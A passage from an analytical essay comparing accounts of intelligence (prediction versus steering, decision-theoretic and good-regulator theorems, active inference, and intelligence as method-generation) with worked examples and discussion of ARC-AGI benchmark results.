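Cases like this suggest distinguishing intelligence from *competence*, the ability to achieve goals. Intelligence is only one cause of competence. Others include willpower, limbs, senses, memory and processing speed. A climber who loses a leg can achieve fewer goals but is no less intelligent. Defining intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals" misses this distinction. The formula partly avoids the mistake because its agent is only a rule for choosing actions. Losing a leg changes what happens when the climber decides to climb, so strictly it changes the environment, not the agent.

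Intelligence is harder to separate from computing power. If someone moves a chess program to a faster computer, it can examine more positions before its time runs out. It then chooses better moves, so the rule itself has changed and its score rises. Legg and Hutter accept this, and call resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent because its brain was smaller. This is a good reply to the proposal to divide achievement by resources. But working out how a faster computer would affect a program requires considering speed and program separately, and a single score for success combines them.

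Hochberg (2024), in *A Theory of Intelligences*, argues instead that a general theory must include outside supports such as technology and society. Whether to include them depends on the purpose. A surveyor's instruments are relevant to predicting whether she can map a valley, but not to deciding whom to train as a surveyor. That choice still leaves open which of the causes of competence is intelligence. One candidate is the ability to build and improve the models and methods one acts on, and Chollet's objection to measuring skill suggests a similar answer.

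The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had defined intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments. But Goertzel (2012), in *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, doubts that this way of thinking applies to minds far beyond ours. He suggests that a fixation on reward may be typical of early minds that live with scarcity, and mentions the apparently intelligent ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, which is hard to describe as seeking rewards. He also quotes Mahoney's comment that evolution, humanity and the internet already have more knowledge and computing power than a human brain, but don't seem to seek rewards, except perhaps for evolution.

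Goertzel calls these thoughts speculative, and Mahoney's examples are weak support, since a library also holds more knowledge than a person but isn't more intelligent. The doubt still shows that indifference and inability can produce the same score on any measure based on rewards. On Alexander and Hutter's symmetrical version, an ocean that ignored all rewards would score exactly zero, as a stone would. Psychologists have a similar problem with animals, because they can't explain a task to a rat and have to use food instead. A rat that has just eaten may ignore the food at the end of a maze even if it knows the way.

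## Whether prediction and steering can be separated

A rat that ignores the food at the end of a maze may still predict correctly where the food is. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares allow for such cases in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by dividing the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. They count anything that predicts and steers as intelligent, however it works inside, just as a rocket engine and an electric motor are both engines. If this division is right, the prediction account and the optimisation account each describe half of intelligence, and neither reduces to the other.

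### One reality, many destinations

*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, the book's online supplement, argues that good predictors tend to agree. Suppose several teams train programs to predict the next picture from a webcam pointed at the sky. The programs may work in very different ways, but every good one will predict blue, grey or black, not plaid, because they all have to match the same sky.

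Skilled steering doesn't converge like this. Two equally able generals on opposite sides of a war may want opposite results, and nobody can judge how well someone ordered a pizza without knowing which toppings she likes. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call the destination a free parameter, meaning that a system's abilities don't determine it. They accept that much of the skill is the same for every destination, since an instructor can teach people to drive without asking where they want to go. They conclude that training an AI to be more capable makes its predictions more accurate but doesn't automatically give it the goals people want.

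The claim that predictions converge holds for minds that start with the same information, as *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* acknowledges. But goals affect what information a mind then collects. A wine merchant and a geologist who spend ten years in the same valley will learn to predict different things about it. An agent may also keep a false belief forever because it never takes the action that would disprove that belief, like the AIXI that expected a penalty for breaking a rule. The claim is most likely to hold for forecasters who observe without acting.

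How separate prediction and steering are also depends on the system. A second supplement, *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, compares two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth learns a map. Alice's knowledge is tied to her destinations, so it hardly helps her get anywhere new. Beth has to spend more time planning, but she can use the same map to go anywhere. Prediction and steering are therefore more separate in Beth than in Alice.

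### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Yudkowsky and Soares also support their division with a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns choices between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who would most like a holiday in Cardiff, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. This ranking doesn't show how much she prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, but one can find out by offering her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. Suppose she has no preference when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. If Amsterdam counts as 0 and Cardiff as 1, Bangkok is worth 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. These numbers are her *utilities*, and a lottery's average utility is its *expected utility*.

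Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that someone's choices maximise expected utility on some such scale if and only if her preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then she likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a given chance of X, and otherwise Z, to the same chance of Y, and otherwise Z.
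- **Continuity:** if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some lottery between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that anything pursuing outcomes is either inefficient or well described by a set of beliefs and a utility function. They illustrate inefficiency with Aesop's fox, who jumps for grapes, can't reach them and decides they are sour. If a rabbit then offers to fetch the grapes for almost nothing and the fox refuses to pay, either he should have accepted or he shouldn't have jumped. His failure at steering has distorted his prediction of how the grapes taste.

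The theorem supports the division less than this suggests. As *There are no coherence theorems* points out, von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, so they didn't show that an agent needs beliefs of its own. A later theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences, which is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares need.

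Even then, choices alone may not separate beliefs from desires. Suppose one woman thinks the chance of rain is 20% and would pay $10 to avoid a soaking, while another thinks it is 40% and would pay $5. An umbrella is worth $2 to each of them, so they will make the same choices about umbrellas. A bet on rain could reveal the difference, but only if a dollar is worth as much to each woman on a wet day as on a dry one, and Savage had to assume something like this.

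An agent can also violate the conditions without being inefficient. Someone may be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against her lost wedding album. She isn't indifferent between them, because adding a dollar to the egg doesn't make her prefer it. The usual argument against such gaps in preference is that she might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, ending up a dollar poorer. But *There are no coherence theorems* shows that she can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. This policy never requires her to act against a preference, even though no single utility function describes her preferences.

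Having a utility function is also weak evidence of steering. A creature that only twitches maximises some utility function, as AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* notes, just as a stone maximises some reward. We can also attribute beliefs to an agent that acts at random. The theorems describe how beliefs and goals would fit together in an agent that has both, but we need other evidence to tell whether an agent that steers well must also predict.

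### Whether a good regulator needs a model

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) seemed to prove that steering a system requires a model of it. The paper studied regulators, which keep outcomes steady despite disturbances. One of its examples is a cow, whose brain makes the body produce more heat when its blood cools. If someone blows ice-cold air past the cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because the skin senses the cold and the nervous system acts before the brain cools.

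In Conant and Ashby's theorem, a system's state and the regulator's response together produce an outcome. The best regulators make the outcome least uncertain, as measured by its *entropy*, or average surprise in bits. They proved that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state.

To prove this, suppose that a regulator's responses in one state sometimes produce outcome A and sometimes outcome B. If A is at least as common as B overall, producing A more often and B less often would make the outcomes more predictable, so this regulator can't be the best. A best regulator's responses in a given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, so it can drop all but one of them.

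This gives a rule that assigns a response to each state, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system. Their use of "model" is broad enough that "heat when it is cold, and stop when it is warm" would qualify, and so could a rule that gives the same response in every state. The theorem also doesn't require the outcomes to be good, so a heater that always keeps a bedroom at exactly 60°C counts as a perfect regulator.

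In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) called Conant and Ashby's claim "simply false" if making a model means reconstructing a system from partial information about it. In his view, they showed only that the best regulator without unnecessary noise is *equivalent* to one that works out the system's state and then acts on it, whether or not it carries out those steps internally. Conant and Ashby noted that some equally successful regulators are not models, though they called these unnecessarily complex.

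Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a more general result by changing what counts as having a model. They showed that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it receives information. These beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities, and they depend as much on the observer's description as on the regulator itself.

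A system's model of the world may also be trivial. A heater that is always on may happen to keep a room between 19°C and 25°C. An observer could say the heater believes that the room is in that range, but this belief never changes and predicts almost nothing. Virgo and colleagues suggest that trivial models like this explain how some simple artificial creatures perform tasks with no apparent model of the world. Steering towards one fixed goal can therefore require very little prediction.

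### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind got a stronger result by assuming a more capable agent, one that can pursue many different goals, each with several steps. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a long repair or find an engineer and report the fault, and it has to judge which is more likely to work.

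Their proof assumes that the world has a finite number of states, and that the agent always knows the current state and can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent has at least two possible actions and doesn't choose among them at random, and that the probabilities of what follows each action never change. Finally, it assumes that for every goal with up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ is the largest fraction by which it can fall short.

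Let *P* be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues proved that someone can estimate *P* just by giving the agent goals and seeing what it chooses, with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method offers the agent bets on its own future. Suppose a robot's attempts to open a stiff door succeed 70% of the time. Someone asks it to try the door ten times and achieve either at most *r* successes or more than *r*. Its first action commits it to one of these goals. When *r* is 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance, so a perfect robot chooses that. When *r* is 7, "at most 7" has a 62% chance, so it switches. The switch at 7 out of 10 indicates that the door opens about 70% of the time. This estimate doesn't require looking inside the robot, and it becomes more precise with more attempts.

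If *P* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the largest possible error is 0.24 for goals of up to 11 steps, 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001 steps. The bound is less informative for rare events. If *P* is 0.001, the possible error at 101 steps is about 0.005, so the agent could treat the event as impossible or as more than five times as likely as it is.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random artificial world with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the assumptions of the proof. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

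The result doesn't hold for agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover even a rough model from such an agent's choices. The agent may need to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the proof to agents that can't see the whole state of the world and to agents that sometimes choose at random. An agent therefore can't avoid learning about its world by acting randomly. For agents that act randomly in a fully visible world, though, δ must be below one half, and the estimates are worse than for agents that don't. Cifuentes also showed that an agent needs to succeed at far fewer goals than the original theorem required, because combinations of two alternatives are enough.

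These theorems give formal support to the difference between Alice and Beth. Someone who can reach only a few places may have memorised the routes, but an agent that can reach almost any place by almost any sequence of stops must have the information in a map. In that sense, steering across many goals requires prediction. Real agents are not competent at every goal, however, so they don't need a complete model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that, in practice, a model should capture the properties relevant to its purpose. That purpose comes from the agent's goals, so even if its model is excellent, those goals may determine what it chooses to predict.

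The theorems also don't show that steering is just prediction. Richens and colleagues prove that a model is present in an agent's pattern of choices, but not that the agent uses it to plan. They also note that an agent could learn a good model but make errors in planning, in which case their method might not recover the model. A good model is therefore necessary for this kind of steering but not sufficient.

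### Making predictions come true

A theory called *active inference* attempts the opposite, reducing steering to prediction. It comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle. *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) explains that this principle describes perception, learning and action as ways of minimising surprise. *Free energy* is a quantity never smaller than the surprise, and a brain could reduce it without calculating the surprise exactly.

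According to predictive processing, the brain can make a prediction come true instead of revising it. Suppose a woman's brain predicts that her body will be at 37°C and she starts to get cold. She could come to expect the cold, but instead she puts on a coat, which makes the prediction true. On this theory, she doesn't need a separate desire for warmth.

The best-known objection is that anyone who wanted only to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing is easier to predict. Yet people and animals leave such rooms. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this objection in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem*, which is written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston's answer is that surprise depends on what the creature expects. People have evolved to expect food, light and company, so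 an empty dark room is very surprising to them, whereas a creature that had evolved to live in dark rooms would stay.

This answers the objection, but it does so by counting goals as predictions. Suppose a hungry man's brain gives eating tonight a probability of 0.9 and going hungry 0.1. Eating would then carry 0.15 bits of surprise and going hungry 3.3 bits, so he looks for food. A man observing a religious fast could have these probabilities reversed, and would avoid food. The two men may agree about where the food is and what will happen if they eat it. They differ only in their "prediction" about whether they will eat, which neither will give up when the evidence goes against it.

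A prediction of that kind works like a goal. Assigning higher probabilities to better outcomes turns a utility function into such a prediction, so the theory can describe any goal. But the expectations are then a free parameter, as the destination is for Yudkowsky and Soares. A forecaster who held on to her expectations in this way would be a bad forecaster.

When two other researchers revived the objection, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) replied differently in *Curious Inferences*. They argue that a creature trying to minimise its errors over a long period has reason to explore, since what it learns now can prevent errors later. This curiosity follows from the mathematics once the creature considers whole sequences of future events, so theorists don't have to add it separately. They also point out that different versions of the theory predict different behaviour in creatures leaving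 dark rooms, so experiments could decide between them.

This explains well why a creature that cares about prediction would leave the room, but less well where it would go next. A hungry woman usually heads for a kitchen she knows well, although she would learn more in a library she has never visited. The theory can explain her choice only if we again assume that she expects food.

### The price of adding a goal

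Even if accurate prediction cannot supply a goal, the goal might seem a small addition. Someone with a perfect predictor could list every possible plan, predict the result of each and carry out the plan with the best result. AIXI chooses its actions in essentially this way. On this view, intelligence is almost entirely prediction, and the goal is used only to choose among the predicted results.

The list of possible plans quickly becomes too long to check. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 plans of five steps, which a computer that checks a billion plans a second would finish in a ten-thousandth of a second. There are 10²⁰ plans of twenty steps, and the same computer would need about 3,200 years to check them. Each further step multiplies the time by ten. Making the predictor more accurate or stating the goal more clearly doesn't shorten the list.

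Rubik's cube shows that accurate prediction and a clear goal aren't enough for steering. Anyone holding a cube can predict exactly what each turn will do, and everyone agrees on the goal. No position needs more than 20 turns to solve. Yet most people who pick up a cube can't solve it, because there are 18 possible turns at each step and so about 10²⁵ sequences of 20 turns. Someone who can solve it in a minute knows a procedure for choosing the turns, but has the same goal as everyone else and no better information about how the cube moves.

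A defender of the prediction account could say that she does predict better, because she can tell which turn will bring her closer to the solution. That is true in a sense, but someone who knows only how the cube moves has all the information needed to make that prediction and still can't make it. Calling the skill prediction doesn't explain how she gets the answer without checking 10²⁵ sequences. The optimisation account has the same gap, since it can measure how rare a solved cube is but can't explain how she found the solution.

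Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model is enough, in principle, to work out a good policy for any well-defined goal, but doing so can take a lot of computation. In their artificial world, with five actions, there are about 95 trillion plans of twenty steps. Because that world has only 20 states, a planner can avoid most of this work by working backwards from the goal. That is a better method than checking every plan, but it isn't contained in the model or the goal.

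### Predictors that need to steer

Prediction also involves steering. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that good predictions about the physical world often require new theories, which have to be tested with experiments. A physicist who discovers halfway through building her apparatus that she needs stronger magnets has to change her plan and get them. She is steering, even if all she wants is an accurate forecast. Astronomers can't experiment on stars, but they still have to decide where to point their telescopes.

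Yudkowsky and Soares extend the point to thinking itself. Someone trying to work out what will happen has to choose which ideas to pursue and in what order, and some choices lead to an answer much faster than others. A system built only to predict may therefore have to become good at pursuing goals along the way, so they doubt that anyone can build a superintelligence that predicts without steering. Prediction and steering are still different things, because people can score a forecast without knowing how the forecaster arrived at it.

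Solomonoff's ideal predictor runs every program, so it doesn't have to choose which ones to examine. An ideal planner likewise checks every plan. With unlimited computing power, prediction and steering therefore separate cleanly, and a perfect predictor needs only a goal in order to steer. Real systems can't examine most programs or plans, so both their forecasts and their plans depend on how well they choose what to examine.

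## Intelligence as the generation of better methods

Ernő Rubik invented his cube in 1974 and, with nobody to learn from, took about a month to solve it. A child with a booklet can now solve it much faster, but few people would say that the child shows more intelligence than Rubik did. On the method account, this is because Rubik devised a method for solving the cube, while the child only uses one.

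A simpler example is adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Adding them one at a time takes 99 additions. But 1 + 100 and 2 + 99 both equal 101, and there are 50 such pairs, so the total is 50 × 101 = 5,050. The same reasoning gives the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to any *n*. For the numbers up to a million, the formula replaces 999,999 additions with one addition, one multiplication and one halving.

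Three pupils might add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and all get 5,050. The first uses a formula her teacher gave her. The second knows both the formula and ordinary addition, and has to judge which one suits the list, since the formula wouldn't work for 3 + 17 + 4. The third has never seen the formula and works it out on the spot. On the method account, the third pupil shows the most intelligence. Mathematicians have known the formula since antiquity, but that doesn't matter because it was new to her.

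### What someone has to produce

People who define intelligence in roughly this way disagree about what it has to produce. According to Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*, the psychologist Jean Piaget saw it as the sophisticated groping we use when we don't know what to do. A pupil who remembers the formula for a problem does know what to do, so the problem hardly tests her intelligence. But Piaget's definition doesn't require the groping to produce a method. A hiker who tests one stone after another may get across a stream without learning anything she can use at the next one.

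The neurobiologist Horace Barlow described intelligence as making a guess that discovers "some new underlying order". In the sum, the order is that every pair adds up to 101. Scientific American points out that this description also covers finding a good analogy, following the logic of an argument and guessing what will happen next. It is close to the prediction account, because a predictor that finds order in a text can compress it. But Barlow's description is about discovering the order, whereas a predictor gets the same score if someone else discovered the order and built it into the predictor.

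In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argued that people are special because they can create new explanations. He distinguishes this ability from prediction by imagining an oracle that can predict the result of any experiment without explaining it. A good explanation, in his view, is hard to vary. The Greek myth that winter comes because the goddess Demeter misses her daughter is easy to vary, since a different god with a different sorrow would account for winter equally well. An explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to change, and it also implies that Australia has summer during Europe's winter.

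Deutsch's version is stricter than asking for a new method. A pupil could write down the totals 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, try formulas until *n*(*n* + 1)/2 fits, and never learn why it works. Deutsch's version seems too strict as a definition of all intelligence, because people often find a method long before they can explain it. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind showed that citrus fruit cures scurvy, before anyone knew of vitamin C. But scurvy also shows why Deutsch values explanations. The Royal Navy later switched from lemons to limes, which contain much less of the vitamin, and scurvy returned on polar expeditions. Someone who knew why lemons worked would not have made that change.

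In *“Intelligence” → “Relentless, Creative Resourcefulness”*, Raymond Arnold describes the habits of people who find new methods. He suggests saying "relentless, creative resourcefulness" instead of "intelligence" when discussing the dangers of AI. Relentless people keep making new attempts after they fail. Resourceful people look for many possible resources and use them in unusual ways, and creative people can see a situation so differently that new kinds of approach occur to them. In one of his examples, Arnold finds a cinema too loud and starts planning how to make every cinema quieter. He considers who sets the volume, what their incentives are and whether audiences like the noise. Then he thinks of asking the front desk to turn the sound down, and that works.

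Creativity and resourcefulness fit the method account better than relentlessness does. The woman who made a brilliant plan for her thesis and then watched television for a year was not relentless, but the plan was intelligent. Arnold notes that difficult mental work doesn't always require these habits. Someone who knows a lot can often match the problem to something familiar, and he thought language models mostly worked this way.

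The researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued in 2023 that a mind that understands far more than all the minds around it must have created that understanding, because it couldn't have copied it from them. He calls this process a trajectory of creativity. Such a mind also learns how to learn, so he suspects that nobody could stop it from improving without stopping it from thinking. A commenter objected that neural networks seem to separate thinking from improving quite easily, because they do a lot of reasoning that they don't retain. This doesn't refute Benson-Tilsen, who was writing about much stronger minds, but it does show that a system can reason without getting better at reasoning.

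### The rate of learning

Measuring a system's skill at one moment gives little information about how it acquired that skill. Wang, in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, therefore distinguishes a system's capability, the problems it can solve now, from its meta-capability, its ability to get better at solving them. On a graph of capability over time, intelligence is roughly the slope, which is zero for an ordinary program however capable it is.

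In people, ability and speed of learning tend to go together. Babies start with similar abilities, so those who learn faster usually end up able to do more. The original IQ tests relied on this. A ten-year-old with an IQ of 120 had learned as much as a typical twelve-year-old. This doesn't hold for computers, because a programmer can build in a skill that a person would have to learn. Wang doesn't think a system that learns is always more useful, because a fixed program is more stable and efficient if the environment never changes.

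Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, considers Wang's definition of intelligence, adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, the most important one yet proposed. His reason is that a system that lacks knowledge and time has to create new programs, meaning new sequences of actions or thoughts. But he finds "adaptation" too broad, since people also say that sand adapts to the shape of a bucket, so he adds that someone must be able to constrain the adaptation at will. For example, one can ask a person to do the dishes before noon, or without breaking any, but one can't instruct sand in this way.

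The slope alone is not a fair measure of intelligence. If two students improve by the same amount in a month, but one had a private tutor and the other had only a textbook, the second probably learns better. In 2019 Chollet proposed a measure that accounts for this. For each task, it multiplies the skill level the learner reaches by how far the task goes beyond the practice examples, then divides by the sum of what the learner already knew about the task and what it got from experience. The final score is a weighted average over a chosen range of tasks.

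Suppose the solution to a task takes 100 bits to describe, and the practice examples account for only 40 of them. The task then has a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. One learner starts with 10 relevant bits and gets another 30 from experience, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. Another learner reaches the same skill but starts with 50 bits and needs another 70 from experience, because it has to go over the same material repeatedly. It scores 0.6 ÷ (0.5 + 0.7) = 0.5. By this measure, the first learner is three times as intelligent on this task.

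### The ARC tests

Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure exactly, because it depends on description lengths. Chollet therefore designed a test, ARC, to hold prior knowledge and experience roughly constant. Each puzzle in the first two versions gives a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic knowledge, such as counting and the idea of an object. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small games with no instructions or stated goal. It scores players partly on how few actions they take, compared with people who are new to the game.

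The first two versions of ARC-AGI seemed very hard for AI until shortly before AI systems mastered them. Chollet said that models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5% on the first version, before OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% (reposted in Willison, 2024). On the second version, the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A year later, four teams scored above 85%, and the winner reached 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 in May 2026. The model often correctly identified what a single action did but misinterpreted the game as a whole.

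By December, the best models had solved nearly all the games, but only when software from their developers preserved their reasoning, as well as their notes, from one move to the next. In the standard test, a model carries forward only the notes it writes.

| Model | Score with notes only | Score with reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
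| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with notes only, at 81.2%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect in July, from preserving an earlier model's reasoning. This fits the commenter's point about discarded reasoning, since a player who works out what a switch does and then forgets has to work it out again.

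ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* contains more direct evidence that a model can make methods. In a separate trial, Astra could write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to model the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. Astra had surely seen maze-solving programs in training, but it had to discover the rules of this game by playing. This behaviour doesn't fit well with Arnold's description of language models as mostly matching problems to things they know.

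ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. According to Faisal, the next version of the test, planned for early 2027, will require new ideas. A perfect score on the current version shows that a system can quickly learn unfamiliar games, but not whether it could invent calculus.

### The argument from bought skill

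The main argument for the method account is that skill can come from a learner's practice or data, or from a designer's work, so performance alone doesn't show intelligence. If we subtract everything these sources contributed, the ability to make new skills remains, and the method account defines intelligence as that ability.

The first premise, that a system's skill can come from its designers or from extensive training, is clearly true. A pocket calculator's skill at arithmetic comes entirely from its designers. The 2025 winners on ARC-AGI-2 needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24%, although Chollet had designed the puzzles so that practice would help little. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, credits a score of 87.22 on the same test to many separate choices about how to design, train and run the system.

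But people can also supply part of the ability to make skills. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write a game's rules as a program, test it against what had happened so far and use it to plan. With this procedure, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%, with no change to its weights. The model still discovered the rules of each game, but people had supplied the method for discovering them. Preserving a model's reasoning is different because it gives the model no advice about how to play.

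If a system gets no credit for abilities that came from elsewhere, people get no credit for being able to learn, since they inherited that ability from their ancestors. Defenders of the method account therefore need to judge a system by what it adds to the abilities it inherited. Chollet's measure does roughly this, because it counts prior knowledge against a system but doesn't disqualify the system for having it.

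The second premise, that performance doesn't show intelligence, is true only of tasks that someone could have prepared for. If someone solves a puzzle that a stranger invented that morning, their performance is good evidence of intelligence. ARC is itself a test of performance. The argument is therefore strong against anyone who equates intelligence with skill at chess, but weaker against Legg and Hutter, whose measure covers more environments than any designer could prepare for one by one. A more careful premise is that performance shows intelligence only when we know what preparation went into it.

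The last step is the weakest, because subtracting practice, data and design leaves other things besides the ability to make skills, such as speed and judgement. A doctor might diagnose a rare disease by choosing the right five tests out of hundreds. The diagnosis seems highly intelligent, even though she didn't invent any of the tests and another hospital may have used the same combination for years. A defender could reasonably say that she made a new plan out of familiar parts, since the formula for the sum also consists of familiar parts. But if the plan suits only this patient, it is an answer rather than a method. Piaget's version accounts for her diagnosis better than the others do, because it requires only that she didn't already know what to do.

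The essayist Paul Graham (2021) also separates intelligence from its products. In *Beyond Smart*, he argues that Einstein was special for his important new ideas and not just for being very smart, and that many smart people never discover anything. He lists other ingredients that new ideas need, including an obsessive interest in a subject and even skill at writing. This is a good objection to measuring intelligence by discoveries, but it is weaker against the method account, which requires methods to be new only to the person who finds them. Smart people who never discover anything new to the world may still work out for themselves what others have to be taught.

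### A search that finds every method

A short program with no built-in knowledge can also produce new methods. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a search that can solve any problem whose answer a program can check. It runs every possible program in parallel but gives shorter ones more time. A program of *L* bits gets 2^−*L* of the total, which is also its starting weight in Solomonoff induction. If no program succeeds within the time allowed, the search doubles the time and starts again.

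Suppose a 20-bit program can solve the problem in 1,000 steps. In a round of 2³⁰ steps, each 20-bit program gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps, which is enough. The search takes about 10⁹ steps, so a computer that runs a billion steps a second would finish in a couple of seconds. If the shortest working program has 200 bits and also takes 1,000 steps, the search needs about 2²⁰⁰ × 1,000, or 10⁶³, steps. The same computer would need more than 10³⁶ times the age of the universe.

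Levin search is a hard case for the method account because it eventually finds every method and is optimal if constant factors are ignored. Apart from the time spent checking answers, it is slower than the best program for a class of problems by at most a constant factor, however large the problems are. Computer scientists often ignore constant factors when they compare methods. But the constant for a 200-bit program is 2²⁰⁰, so a definition of intelligence that ignored it would rank Levin search above every mathematician.

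Chollet's formula has a similar weakness, because it counts information but not computation. Levin search starts with almost no knowledge and can test every program on the same three examples. If the first program that fits is usually right, the formula would give the search an extremely high score. "Efficiently" has to cover computation as well as experience to exclude Levin search. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accordingly plots scores against cost and describes true intelligence as solving problems with minimal resources.

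Two players can rank differently depending on which resource is counted. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of the levels it played, so by that measure it learned the games more efficiently than people did. But its best run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed, so the same money would have bought more than a thousand completed games, far more than the test contains. The energy a person's brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Yudkowsky had the same difficulty when he tried to divide optimisation power by resources.

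One could avoid choosing relative weights for different resources by comparing a system with Levin search. If the search would need 10⁶³ steps to find a method and a mathematician finds it in 10¹⁸, she has reduced the work by a factor of 10⁴⁵, or about 150 bits. Levin search would score zero by definition. But someone who copied the method from a book would score even higher than the mathematician, so the comparison must also account for what each knew at the start. That requires Chollet's accounting of information and a separate accounting of computation.

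"Better" needs a definition too. A better method has to save effort over the problems still to come, even after counting the effort of finding it. Suppose a pupil takes five minutes to add the numbers from 1 to 100, half an hour to work out the formula, and ten seconds to use it. The formula saves her time overall only from the seventh such sum, so looking for it would not be worthwhile if only the current sum mattered. Whether a method saves effort depends on what the later problems are. For a bookkeeper with irregular lists of figures, ordinary addition remains the better method.

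Requiring an intelligent system to keep the methods it finds would exclude Levin search, which starts from scratch on each problem, but it would also wrongly exclude people with amnesia. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events, yet he still scored above average on intelligence tests. Within a single puzzle, he could use the result of one attempt to choose the next, whereas Levin search doesn't use a program's failure to judge which of the others is more likely to work. Piaget's word "sophisticated" is therefore essential, because Levin search gropes without sophistication. In Arnold's terms, it is relentless but not creative or resourceful.

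In *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving* (2002), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber changed the search so that it stores each successful program and later programs can reuse it. Suppose that the 200-bit program consists of ten 20-bit pieces, each of which solves some easier problem. Finding all ten takes about 10¹⁰ steps. If it takes 4 bits to name a stored piece, a program that calls all ten in the right order needs only 40 bits. Finding that program takes about 10¹⁵ steps, so the same computer can finish within a month, when it would otherwise have needed longer than the age of the universe.

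In Schmidhuber's experiments, the system learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 30 disks, the shortest solution has more than a billion moves, but the method is short. The player moves every disk except the largest to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the others on top of it, using the same method for each smaller stack. The system found a program that works for any number of disks.

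Reusing old programs doesn't help if they are irrelevant, and searching through a large store of them takes time. In a longer paper, *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber notes that a learner may therefore also have to improve how it uses its earlier solutions. The order of the problems also matters, and in the experiments a person chose it. Rubik had only the cube, so he had to think of the easier problems himself as well as solve them. He made progress by looking for short sequences of turns that rearrange a few pieces and leave the rest in place.

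## Whether finding methods is only optimisation one level up

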